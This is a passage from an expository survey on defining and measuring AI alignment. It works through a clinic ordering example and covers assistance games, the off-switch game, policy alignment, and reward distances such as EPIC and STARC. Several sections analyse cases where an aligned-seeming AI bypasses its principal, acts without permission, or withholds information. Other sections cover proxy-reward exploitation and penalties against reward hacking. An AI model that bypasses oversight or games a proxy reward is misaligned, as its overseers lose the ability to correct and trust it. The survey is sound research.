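Here $P_A$ is the agent's own probability distribution, given its evidence $e$, over the state of the world and the principal's wishes. The agent may be wrong about either.

Christiano meant his definition *de dicto*. On this reading, the assistant who buys apples counts as aligned because it is trying to buy "whatever fruit H wants", even though H wants oranges. The *de re* reading replaces that description with the fruit that fits it, and the assistant is not trying to buy oranges. The formula gives the *de dicto* reading because $\theta$ is inside the sum. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 0.8 chance that H prefers apples and a 0.2 chance that H prefers oranges, and that the right fruit gives H utility 1 and the wrong fruit 0. Buying apples then has expected utility 0.8, and buying oranges 0.2. If the assistant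 can ask first, but asking annoys H enough to reduce utility by $c$, then asking has expected utility $1-c$, so the assistant should ask whenever $c$ is below 0.2. Christiano wanted an aligned AI to decide whether to interrupt in roughly this way.

The helper satisfies the formula and the score-seeker does not, so the formula seems to pass both the motive question and the mistake question. But it puts no limits on $P_A$, so the score-seeker would satisfy it too if we redescribed it as a helper that is certain the manager wants a high supplier score. A complaint from the manager would make a merely confident helper less confident and might change its next order. But Bayes' rule never changes a probability of exactly 1, so a helper that is certain and wrong behaves just like an agent that doesn't care about her.

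So the definition must require that the agent can learn what the principal wants. Even an agent that learns may have too narrow a range of hypotheses. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers a robot that takes orders from a human but whose model of her preferences omits something she cares about. The robot continues to take suboptimal actions with positive probability indefinitely.

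### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents the best-known formal model of an agent that learns what its principal wants. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from her behaviour. A robot that adopted this function as its own would watch people drink coffee in the morning and end up wanting coffee itself. In the cooperative model, the robot instead has the fixed objective of maximising the human's reward, and has to find out what that reward is.

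Their model is a game between a human and a robot, and researchers now call games of this kind assistance games. A parameter $\theta$ determines the reward function $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which depends on the state of the world and on both players' actions. Only the human observes $\theta$. At each step both players see the state, act, see each other's action and receive the same reward. An optimal pair of policies maximises

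$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\Big]$$

The expectation uses a prior $P_0(s_0,\theta)$ over starting states and reward parameters, and both players know this prior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that there is an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's behaviour depends only on the current state and its belief about $\theta$.

The human in this game often does better by teaching the robot, though nobody tells her to. In one example, she makes two items of office supplies while the robot watches, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and each staple $1-\theta$. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.53 and the robot initially considers all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.06, rather than one of each, worth 1. A robot that assumes she acts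 as if alone would infer from two paperclips that $\theta$ is between 0.5 and 1 and make 90 paperclips, worth 47.7 to her. If she makes one of each, it infers that $\theta$ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.06 on her own items by making one of each, but gains 2.3 on the robot's.

A person can't always correct the robot this way. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot who build one of two block shapes together. At a certain stage, the only efficient move towards the shape she wants is a block on the side. For the other shape, a block on the side and a block on top are equally good. A robot that assumes she acts as if alone gives the side move a probability of 1 under her shape and ½ under the other. If its initial belief in her shape is $b$, then after she places a block on the side its belief becomes

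$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

For $b = 0.3$, this is about 0.46, so the robot still builds the wrong shape. Whenever $b$ is below ⅓, no move of hers will stop it. A robot that expects her to be teaching does better, because it interprets the side block as a deliberate signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in a certain class of games such a robot can identify the goal in one step, whatever its initial belief.

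Computing the best joint behaviour is hard even though both players want the same thing. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning methods that provably come close when the game is repeated and the human's preferences may change between rounds. In the long run, the pair's average utility is at least a fraction $1 - 1/e$, about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have achieved. The paper also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger fraction unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt.

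The shared prior is the assumption that matters most for the clinic example. In the 2016 game, both players see the state and begin with the same probabilities, so the human's only private information is $\theta$. The game therefore doesn't cover a manager and an AI who disagree about the flu. Later work often assumes a shared prior too. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models a human who makes errors, but assumes that the distributions of her tastes and errors are common knowledge.

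### The off switch

Assistance games also give a reason for an AI to let people stop it. In a game by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, a robot can act at once, which is worth an unknown amount $U$ to the human, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait, and the human then either allows it or presses the off switch. A rational human who knows $U$ allows the action when $U$ is positive. The robot's incentive to wait is the difference between the value of waiting and the value of the better alternative:

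$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$$

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 0.7 chance the action is worth 10 and a 0.3 chance it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 4. Waiting is worth 7 because the human will block the action in the bad case, so $\Delta$ is 3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a rational human, $\Delta$ is never negative and is strictly positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

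The result weakens if the human makes mistakes. If she presses the wrong button with probability $\varepsilon$, waiting is worth $7 - 10\varepsilon$, which beats acting only when $\varepsilon$ is below 0.3. A robot certain that the action is worth 10 would act at once if it saw any chance of an error. Acting without waiting is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is boundedly rational, the robot must be uncertain to leave the switch alone. But in the 2016 simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched its evidence, and more doubt made it defer more but achieve less.

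The clinic's helper would not defer to the manager. Suppose it can propose order B, and the clinic will place order A if she refuses. The helper knows her utilities and her forecast, so it expects her to refuse. By its own forecast, waiting for her answer is worth 6 and ordering B without asking is worth 8. Her refusal wouldn't change these estimates, because the helper already knows that she refuses based on a forecast it considers wrong. So an agent can satisfy the intent-alignment formula and still have a reason to bypass its principal. That reason can disappear if she wants the AI to consult her, since $U_\theta$ should then include a penalty for bypassing her, but the penalty must exceed 2 to change the helper's choice.

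According to *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), the off-switch result has a more basic limitation. It applies only to an agent that is already trying to optimise the human's utility, and nobody knows how to guarantee that. The score-seeker, which is not trying to do this, would not have the same reason to wait.

### When each side knows something different

The AI and the manager may differ because they have seen different evidence. For example, the AI may have read hospital admissions data while the manager has talked to local doctors. Later work extends assistance games to such cases while keeping the shared prior. In a game from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), a person asks an AI to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether its code is legacy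 or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. The table gives the payoff from running the code, and not running it is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human should refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. They do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which gives an average of 7/4. So an AI that has exactly the same interests as a perfectly rational human should sometimes act without her permission.

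Garber and colleagues also proved that if one party's observations add nothing to the other's, the better-informed party can make every decision. In some games, telling the AI less or telling the human more makes the AI defer less.

The manager and the AI could also communicate. If either could tell the other everything they know, the one who received the information could safely decide alone. Limited communication is less reliable, and Garber and colleagues found cases where it makes the AI defer less to the manager.

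An aligned AI may even have a reason to hide information. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person who must pick one of ten versions of CUDA, software for running programs on graphics chips. She can see which versions are available but not which are compatible with her other software. The AI knows which are compatible but can communicate only by removing entries from her list, so it should remove the incompatible ones. In some games of this kind, every optimal pair of policies requires the AI to withhold information.

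Someone who knows that the AI removes incompatible versions learns more from the shortened list than from the full one, so this isn't quite deception. Emmons and colleagues proved that some optimal pair of policies always exists in which the AI doesn't make the human's observations less informative, once one takes its whole policy into account. An AI with an unlimited communication channel to the human doesn't need to remove entries.

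Both proofs assume that the human responds optimally. In another example, she picks the worse of two options more often when their values are closer. She has to choose between a flag worth nothing and a better one worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary identifies only the better flag. Under the paper's standard model of human error, she earns about 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, so the AI should show her the summary.

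In all these games, the players' beliefs differ because their evidence differs, and full communication would remove the difference. If the clinic manager read the admissions data and agreed that 0.8 was right, it would not matter whose beliefs the agent used. The question is hard when the principal and agent have seen all the evidence and still disagree, or when they have no time to share what they know.

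### Using the principal's beliefs as well

Demski addressed that case in *Policy Alignment* (2018). He proposed that the AI should choose the action with the highest expected utility by the human's probabilities $P_H$ as well as her utilities $U_H$:

$$\arg\max_{i} \sum_{s \in S} P_H(s \mid e \to a_i)\, U_H(s)$$

Here $e \to a_i$ is the proposition that the AI takes action $a_i$ when its own state of knowledge is $e$, and $S$ is the set of complete descriptions of the world. One advantage of the formula is that it gives the same answer for all pairs of beliefs and utilities that produce the same choices.

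In Demski's main example, the "very different prior", an AI and humans see the same evidence about a plan, but the AI expects many good consequences and the humans expect many bad ones. There is no time to test who is right. An AI that optimises human utility according to its own beliefs carries out the plan, but a policy-aligned AI doesn't. Demski granted that the first AI might have set up safeguards in advance, because people want a say in big decisions.

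Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected that an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers, but has no chance to explain how, should buy the ticket even though its owner would think this a waste of money. Demski replied that whether it should buy depends on whether the owner thinks the AI's beliefs about lottery tickets are well calibrated, meaning that things it calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. If she does, she will approve of a policy of buying tickets when the AI is confident, and a policy-aligned AI will buy. Otherwise, she has no reason to want the AI to buy a ticket.

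The reply works because the formula evaluates a policy, "order B when you know $e$", before the manager has heard what the AI knows. Suppose she thinks this AI is $r$ times as likely to forecast 0.8 before a bad season as before a mild one. Her odds of a bad season start at 0.3 to 0.7, and the forecast multiplies them by $r$. She would want the AI to order B if $r$ is above 3.5, which takes her probability past 0.6. To adopt the forecast of 0.8 itself, she would need $r$ to be about 9.3. So a policy-aligned AI orders B for a manager who trusts its forecasts only moderately, and A for one who trusts them less. (A principal who would accept the AI's judgement on any decision at all has what philosophers call total trust in it.)

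Shah wasn't satisfied, because he thought that in some cases where an AI's beliefs differ from a person's, one of them is just right and the other wrong. He also thought that an AI which optimised the true utility function well would buy the ticket. He said he would be happy with an AI that somehow had the true utility function and perfectly accurate beliefs, even if it couldn't explain itself to anyone. Demski didn't necessarily object to that goal, but he meant something different by alignment, since people would have no grounds for trusting such an AI and might reasonably want to shut it down.

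Shah also worried about manipulation. If the AI explains its plan and the manager is persuaded, her beliefs have changed, so an AI that serves her current beliefs has a reason to change them. This worry applies to versions of the formula that keep updating to her latest beliefs. Demski's formula uses her initial beliefs, so she would have to approve of the persuasion in advance. Wei Dai, who suggested the name "policy alignment", was so unsure what his own probabilities should be that he didn't want an AI to adopt them uncritically. If there is an objectively correct prior, he would rather the AI worked it out.

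A policy-aligned AI also needs its own beliefs, if only to estimate the principal's. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models roughly this kind of assistant. It continually updates its estimate of the cognitive limits of a person with biased beliefs, and uses that estimate to predict how she will react to help. Such estimates can be wrong, but Demski thought this less dangerous, because an AI that knows people would strongly object to a plan won't carry it out, however good it thinks the plan is.

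For the clinic, policy alignment gives the answer most managers would probably want, since few would hire an assistant who overrides them on a disputed forecast. It does less well on the mistake question, because a manager with little faith in the AI's forecasts would have to call it misaligned for ordering B, even though it wants everything she wants. The answer to the motive question depends on how one reads the formula. If the formula tests only which order the AI places, the deterred score-seeker passes. But Demski used the term "policy alignment" for any attempt to approximate the formula, and the score-seeker isn't attempting that.

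One commenter on Demski's post suggested a compromise that seems sensible in practice, in which the AI uses its own beliefs but must ask whenever its choice differs too much from a policy-aligned AI's.

### Ideal agents

Another approach is to set mistaken beliefs aside by asking what the agent would do if it made no mistakes. Hubinger (2020), in *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology*, built a set of definitions this way:

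- An agent is impact aligned if it doesn't take actions that people would judge bad, dangerous or catastrophic.
- An agent is intent aligned if the optimal policy for its behavioural objective is impact aligned. The behavioural objective is what the agent appears to be optimising, as perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover it.
- An objective function is outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, with perfect training and unlimited data, is intent aligned.

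An earlier version of Hubinger's definitions defined intent alignment in terms of outer alignment and outer alignment in terms of intent alignment. After a reader noticed the circularity, Hubinger rewrote it in terms of optimal policies.

These definitions don't penalise the helper for its forecast. If its choices across many winters reveal the manager's utility function, the question is what an optimal agent with that function would do. The score-seeker's optimal policy is to order C, so it fails. But Hubinger's intent alignment, unlike Christiano's, depends only on behaviour, so two agents with the same policy appear to optimise the same thing. If an audit is always possible, the deterred score-seeker has the same policy as a helper with the manager's forecast, and is judged the same way. In *Re-Define Intent Alignment?*, Demski considered using the model's internal objective instead. That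 would be closer to the ordinary meaning of "intent", but it assumes that the model has such an objective.

Hubinger treats competence as a separate condition. He calls an agent capability robust if it performs well on its objective in new situations, and an intent-aligned agent that is also capability robust is supposed to be impact aligned. One critic raised the case of a well-meaning researcher who unwittingly builds a dangerous AI. The researcher's intentions are good, so the researcher must lack capability robustness. But the definition doesn't specify how well an agent must perform, and no agent can perform well in every conceivable situation.

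A more general objection is that optimal behaviour may never occur. A weak robot that wants only to beat someone at chess will look for good moves, but a much stronger one might drug its opponent's tea. Hubinger's definition counts the weak robot as misaligned because of what an optimal one would do, even if the weak one never does any harm. CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023) summarises an essay in which Alex Turner criticised the strategy behind such definitions, which is to express what people want in a loss function, train the AI on it, and get the AI to care about nothing else. Turner argued that each step involves an unnecessary difficulty or assumption. If a trained model never comes close to optimising anything, the optimal policy for its objective may be a poor guide to what it will do. Hubinger's definition is more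 useful as a warning about what could go wrong as a system with the same objective becomes more capable.

Christiano raised a similar problem in an exchange with Wei Dai, who had suggested defining an aligned AI by how it would behave with infinite computation. Christiano objected that this definition doesn't describe the AI people actually run. For example, the AI's imperfect model of its users would not affect whether it met the definition, but would matter a great deal in practice. He suggested the separate term "asymptotically aligned" for a system that makes optimal decisions according to the operator's "preferences" when given infinite computing power and perfect information about the operator, including what the operator knows about the world.

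He put the last word in curly brackets as a placeholder for something nobody had yet defined, which was to include the operator's enlightened preferences, beliefs and decision theory. If the clinic's helper had perfect information about the manager, it would know all her evidence for a mild winter as well as its own evidence for a bad one. Whether it should then order A or B depends on how much, if at all, her forecast of 0.3 would change if her beliefs were enlightened, and Christiano left that open.

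## How can the degree of misalignment be measured?

A yes-or-no definition of alignment doesn't much help a clinic manager choose between two imperfect AIs, or a researcher judge whether a change in training improved a model. Researchers have proposed several numerical measures for such comparisons, and they measure different things. Regret is how much worse off the principal is with the agent's choice than with the best available one. A distance between objectives compares the agent's utility or reward function with the principal's, regardless of how the agent behaves. A divergence between policies compares only the behavior of two agents, not their objectives.

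### What the principal loses

Regret is close to Jensen and Meckling's residual loss, but in utility instead of money, which creates a problem of units. If all the manager's utilities double, her regret doubles too, though nothing has changed for her. Dividing by the gap between her best and worst options solves this:

$$\text{normalised regret}(a) = \frac{\max_{a'} EU(a') - EU(a)}{\max_{a'} EU(a') - \min_{a'} EU(a')}$$

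Normalised regret is 0 for the best order available and 1 for the worst. With the manager's forecast of 0.3, orders A, B and C have expected utilities of 6, 3 and 2, so the normalised regret of B is (6 − 3)/(6 − 2), or 0.75. The other rows repeat this calculation, changing only the forecast.

| Chance of a bad season | Regret of A | Regret of B | Regret of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
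| 0.3 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.43 | 0 | 1 |

The helper wants exactly what the manager wants, but its order, B, has a regret of 0.75 under the manager's forecast. Under the helper's own forecast of 0.8, B has a regret of 0 and the order the manager prefers has a regret of 0.33. Regret can therefore be calculated only after choosing whose probabilities to use.

The result also depends on the other options. If the supplier adds a fourth order that the manager rates at −94, the gap between best and worst grows from 4 to 100 and the regret of C falls from 1 to 0.04, though C is no better for her than before.

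Regret is a behavioural measure, so the deterred score-seeker, which orders A, has a regret of 0, the same as a helper that shares the manager's forecast. A high regret also doesn't show whether the agent was mistaken or had other aims. However, regret measures the loss the principal actually suffers. It can be calculated for any system whose choices are observable, without a theory of what the system wants, as long as the principal's utilities are known.

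### Distance between objectives

The Euclidean distance between two utility functions compares aims directly, but it is a poor measure of misalignment. The manager assigns the three outcomes utilities of 6, 3 and 2. The rescaled copy of her utilities, at 17, 11 and 9, is a distance of 15.3 from hers, while the score-seeker's, at 5, 4 and 9, are only 7.1 away. By this measure the harmless copy is about twice as misaligned as the agent that ignores her. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that the error has no limit. Two reward functions that rank all policies identically can be arbitrarily far apart, and two that rank them in opposite orders can be arbitrarily close if both are small enough.

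*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that avoids this. It was meant for checking reward functions learned from human data. The usual check is to train a policy on the learned function and watch what it does, but that takes a lot of computation. It also doesn't show whether a failure comes from the reward function or the training, and a policy can behave well in the test environment even if the reward function wrongly ranks the options the policy doesn't choose.

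EPIC first removes any potential shaping, the kind of bonus that cancels out over a whole run:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are states and actions drawn at random from fixed distributions. If a developer has added a bonus for arriving in $s'$, the bonus raises the first term and lowers the average reward for leaving $s'$ by the same amount, so the two cancel. EPIC then takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted reward functions and converts it to a distance:

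$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent reward functions, even if their scales differ, and 1 for exactly opposed ones. For a single choice like the winter order, the adjustment subtracts the average. If the three orders have equal weight, the distance from the manager's reward function is 0 for the rescaled copy and 0.88 for the score-seeker's.

The correlation depends on which transitions are included and how they are weighted, which Gleave and colleagues call the coverage distribution. They tested the resulting distance on a simulated point that had to move around a wall to reach a goal. Measured on transitions from random movement, two learned reward functions were within 0.07 of the true one, and agents trained on them did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Two others, at distances of 0.57 and 0.78, produced much worse agents. The same pattern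 held in a second maze with the wall in a different place.

They also designed a reward function, Mirage, to break the method. It was identical to the true one except for a larger reward at a spot on the wrong side of the wall. Its distance from the true reward was 0.00005 when measured on an expert's routes, which hardly ever go there, and about 0.4 on a mixture of expert and random movement. Agents trained on Mirage did about as badly as those trained on the worst learned reward function. A small EPIC distance is therefore reassuring only if the coverage includes the places an agent might reach.

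### What a distance implies about regret

If a distance is small, the principal would like to know that she can't lose much. Skalse and colleagues call a distance $d$ *sound* if it gives such a guarantee. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ under the true reward function $R_1$, and $J_2(\pi)$ the same under a substitute, $R_2$. Then $d$ is sound if there is a constant $U$ such that, whenever $R_2$ ranks $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$,

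$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U \cdot \big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\cdot d(R_1,R_2)$$

The left side is what the principal loses if someone uses $R_2$ to replace $\pi_1$ with $\pi_2$. The bracket is the gap between her best and worst policies, as in normalised regret. A distance is *complete* if, for some positive constant $L$, there is always a pair of policies for which the loss is at least $L$ times the bracket times the distance. A further condition covers reward functions that are indifferent between all policies. Soundness guarantees that a small distance means a small normalised loss, up to the constant, and completeness ensures that the distance is large only if some loss is possible.

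EPIC has neither property. Gleave and colleagues proved a bound on regret, but it multiplies the distance by the overall size of the reward function instead of by the gap between the best and worst policies. A reward function can be very large even when the choice of policy hardly matters. If its size is 1,000 and the best and worst policies differ by 1, the bound at an EPIC distance of 0.001 still allows a loss of about 1, which is the full difference between those policies. EPIC is also not complete, because it can assign a positive distance to two reward functions that rank all policies the same way.

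STARC, which stands for standardised reward comparison, removes one more harmless difference before comparing. Two reward functions can reward the separate results of an action differently but give the action the same average, like the two that both valued order B at 3 when the chance of a bad season was 0.3. One way to remove this along with potential shaping is

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big]$$

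where $S'$ is the state that action $a$ leads to, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected future reward from state $s$ under some fixed policy, such as acting at random. STARC then divides the result by its size and measures the distance between the two standardised functions.

Skalse and colleagues proved that every distance of this form is sound and complete, and is 0 exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies alike. They also proved that any other sound and complete distance can differ from theirs only by constant factors. In a sense this settles how to measure the distance between two reward functions, but it leaves open the size of the constants, which affects how much loss a given distance allows.

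To provide these guarantees, STARC has to depend on how the environment works. Gleave and colleagues had already noted that no distance can give a lower bound on regret that holds in every environment. If the next state were random whatever the agent did, all policies would do equally well and no reward function could cause a loss. EPIC ignores the environment's dynamics, which is an advantage for a reward function that will be used somewhere unfamiliar, whereas STARC needs at least samples from the environment.

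Skalse and colleagues compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a comparable version of STARC, or 0.873 with a different way of measuring size. In a larger simulation, they had to estimate the distances by sampling. The estimates put the reward functions in the expected order, but their values were not very informative. A reward function equivalent to the true one, whose distance should have been 0, came out at 0.90, and the exact opposite of the true one came out at 1.71.

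### Separating alignment from capability

EPIC and STARC compare reward functions, but a principal has to deal with an agent, which may also be bad at getting what it wants. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, measure the two things separately. They first standardise each utility function by subtracting a central value, such as the average, and dividing by the size of what remains. If $\hat u_\nu$ is the principal's standardised utility function, $u_\nu$ the agent's, and $m$ the measure of size, the individual alignment score is

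$$IA = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\, m(\hat u_\nu - u_\nu)$$

For the manager and the score-seeker, subtracting the averages turns (6, 3, 2) into (2.33, −0.67, −1.67) and (5, 4, 9) into (−1, −2, 3). Dividing each by its Euclidean length gives (0.79, −0.23, −0.57) and (−0.27, −0.53, 0.80). The length of the difference is 1.76, so the alignment score is about 0.12. This equals one minus the EPIC distance of 0.88, because the two calculations are the same for a single choice. The rescaled copy scores 1, and an agent with exactly opposite preferences scores 0. The AI that is indifferent to everything, which Worley's formula counted as aligned with everyone, scores 0.5.

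The helper's and the manager's expected utilities must be calculated from the same forecast. If the helper's came from its own forecast, they would be 6, 8 and 2, and it would score only 0.46 against the manager. A disagreement about influenza would then look like a difference in aims.

Capability is how well the agent does by its own utility function. It is 1 if the agent achieves the best result open to it and 0 if it achieves the worst. In the clinic, capability is one minus the agent's normalised regret, calculated with the agent's utilities instead of the principal's.

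| Agent | Order | Manager's regret | Alignment score | Capability, by the manager's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helper | B | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Helper with the manager's forecast | A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Score-seeker | C | 1 | 0.12 | 1 |
| Deterred score-seeker | A | 0 | 0.12 | 1 |

We can use these two scores to answer both the mistake question and the motive question. The helper is fully aligned, but its forecasts are poor in the manager's judgment. The score-seeker is very good at getting something she doesn't want. The two agents that order A have the same regret but different alignment scores.

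However, the measure depends on motives only if the utility function records what the agent wants and leaves out penalties imposed by others. Sourbut and colleagues assign payoffs to the options the players choose, so a penalty for choosing C could count as part of the agent's utility. Suppose the threat of an audit takes 5 points off order C for the deterred score-seeker, leaving it with payoffs of 5, 4 and 4. Its alignment score is then 0.88, although it still wants only a high supplier score.

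The paper is mainly about what happens when several principals each have their own agent. In its example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a seafront road. The motorway is worth 6 to each car and the seafront 2, but congestion takes off 3 if both choose the motorway and 2 if both choose the seafront. The best available average is 4, with one car on each road, although each car would ideally get 6. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in some games, perfectly aligned and perfectly capable agents still produce almost the worst possible average. They therefore add two measures for the group: collective alignment, which is how similar the agents' preferences are, and collective capability, which is how much of the loss from their conflicting incentives the agents avoid.

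They wanted the four measures to meet these requirements:

- Any combination of values is possible, so that no measure determines another.
- Individual alignment is perfect only if the two parties have identical preferences, and zero only if their preferences are opposite. Collective alignment is perfect only if everyone's preferences are identical.
- Agents with maximal capabilities get the best total result for themselves, and if each is also perfectly aligned with its principal, the principals get their best total result too.
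- If preferences are identical, everybody can have their favourite outcome at once.
- Changes that preserve the underlying preferences, such as rescaling, don't alter the measures.

The third requirement holds only if the agents' utilities are on matching scales. Rescaling an agent's utilities doesn't affect its individual alignment, so one agent's utilities may be much larger than another's. The agents' total utility then gives the first agent's principal more weight than the principals' total would. Without matching scales, the result is only Pareto-optimal for the principals, meaning that no principal could do better without another doing worse.

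In simulations of random games with about ten outcomes, the principals' average result improved as each of the four measures rose. Alignment mattered more than capability, which Sourbut and colleagues attribute to how easy it is to coordinate in such small games. They also tried to estimate the measures from samples. Alignment was fairly easy to estimate because they assumed that the observer sees the payoffs of both principal and agent for each sampled outcome. That assumption is hard to satisfy for a trained neural network, because nobody has a list of its payoffs. Capability was harder to estimate in their setting, since it requires knowing what the agent could have achieved but didn't.

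### Divergence between policies

Developers often compare policies rather than aims, because behaviour is easier to observe. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots, the model learns to maximise a reward predicted by a second model, which is trained on people's judgements. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the model's response probabilities move away from those of the original model. The penalty limits how far training can exploit faults in the predicted reward.

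Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that for agents that act over many steps, comparing actions is the wrong test. Suppose a new ordering system behaves exactly like the old one, except that each day it has a 1% chance of cancelling the clinic's account with its supplier. On any given day the two systems are almost indistinguishable, but after 100 days the new one has probably (63%) cancelled the account. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare occupancy measures, which record how often a policy is in each state and takes each action there, with later steps counting for less:

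$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{1}\{s_t=s,\ a_t=a\}\Big]$$

One of their tests used a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward was the patient's health, and the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy trained on the proxy could give only a little less insulin than the original policy at each moment and still push patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Scores nearer zero are better. The original policy scored −72.6, and training on the proxy without any penalty gave −599. Penalizing differences in actions brought the score to −74.8, no better than the original policy. Penalizing differences in occupancy gave −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward.

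The second kind of penalty also comes with a guarantee. Suppose that under the original policy the proxy has a correlation of $r$ with the true reward. Then, counting each reward in its own standard deviations under that policy,

$$\text{true improvement} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\text{proxy improvement} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

Here $\chi^2$ measures the divergence between the two occupancy measures and is 0 if they are the same. If $r$ is 0.8 and the proxy improves by 1, the true reward improves by at least 0.5 when $\chi^2$ is 1, but when $\chi^2$ is 4 the lower bound is −0.25, which no longer guarantees an improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that almost no penalty on actions alone can give a guarantee like this. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) develops another training method from the same framework.

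For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the two comparisons are equivalent, so the usual penalty is no worse in this respect. The comparisons differ once a model holds long conversations or uses tools.

Either way, the divergence is measured from a reference policy, so how well it measures misalignment depends on how good an agent the reference is. It also doesn't depend on aims. If an audit is always possible, the deterred score-seeker and a helper with the manager's forecast have a divergence of 0. Even in less contrived cases, similar behaviour need not suggest similar aims. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* for agents whose behaviour varies smoothly with their reward function, such as those that usually but not always pick the better option. For any such model of behaviour, two reward functions can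 be nearly as far apart as STARC allows and still produce policies that are as close as you like. For example, an agent that barely cares about the clinic will choose nearly at random, whether it slightly favours what the manager wants or slightly opposes it.

### Misalignment within a group

All of these measures except the collective ones compare an agent with one principal or one reference. Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, treat misalignment as a property of a population, which may include both people and AIs. Their score is the probability that two members drawn at random have conflicting goals in a given problem area. If all the goals exclude one another, and $n_g$ of the $n$ members hold goal $g$, the score is

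$$\frac{\sum_{g<g'} 2\,n_g\,n_{g'}}{n(n-1)}$$

Suppose that of nine staff at the clinic, five want order A and four want B, while the AI wants C. Then 29 of the 45 possible pairs conflict, so the score is 0.64. In a large population split evenly between $k$ goals, the score approaches $(k-1)/k$, which is about 0.5 for two goals and 0.75 for four. Goals can also conflict partially. When there are several problem areas, Kierans and colleagues average the scores, giving each conflict more weight if the two members care more about that area.

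Scoring each area separately is useful because alignment often varies from one to another. In their example, the recommender system in a shop's app quickly brings up a busy parent's usual groceries, which suits both the parent and the shop. Late one night after a holiday, the same system recommends one clearance item after another. The parent buys a pile of things they don't need and returns them, which also costs the shop money. A single score would hide the difference between these two situations.

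The score is less useful for judging whether an AI serves its principal. It would fall to 0.53 if the clinic's AI switched from C to A, and to 0.56 if it switched from C to B. So an AI working for one of the four people who want B would lower the score more by siding with the majority than by siding with its principal. Because the score depends on goals as well as behaviour, it could distinguish the deterred score-seeker from a helper. But someone has to supply the goals, and Kierans and colleagues leave open how to find them out.

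The weights can also produce odd results. In another example, a self-driving car and a pedestrian both want to avoid a collision, but the pedestrian cares more, with a weight of 0.9 against the car's 0.5. Kierans and colleagues take the average of the two weights, 0.7, as the misalignment. If the car cared as much as the pedestrian, the misalignment under this formula would rise to 0.9.

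## How much misalignment can a principal accept?

A principal who has measured an agent's misalignment still has to decide whether to use the agent. A small mismatch between their aims may do her almost no harm or lose her almost everything, depending on what the agent can change, how hard it optimises, and how much better it is at the task than she is.

### Proxies that leave something out

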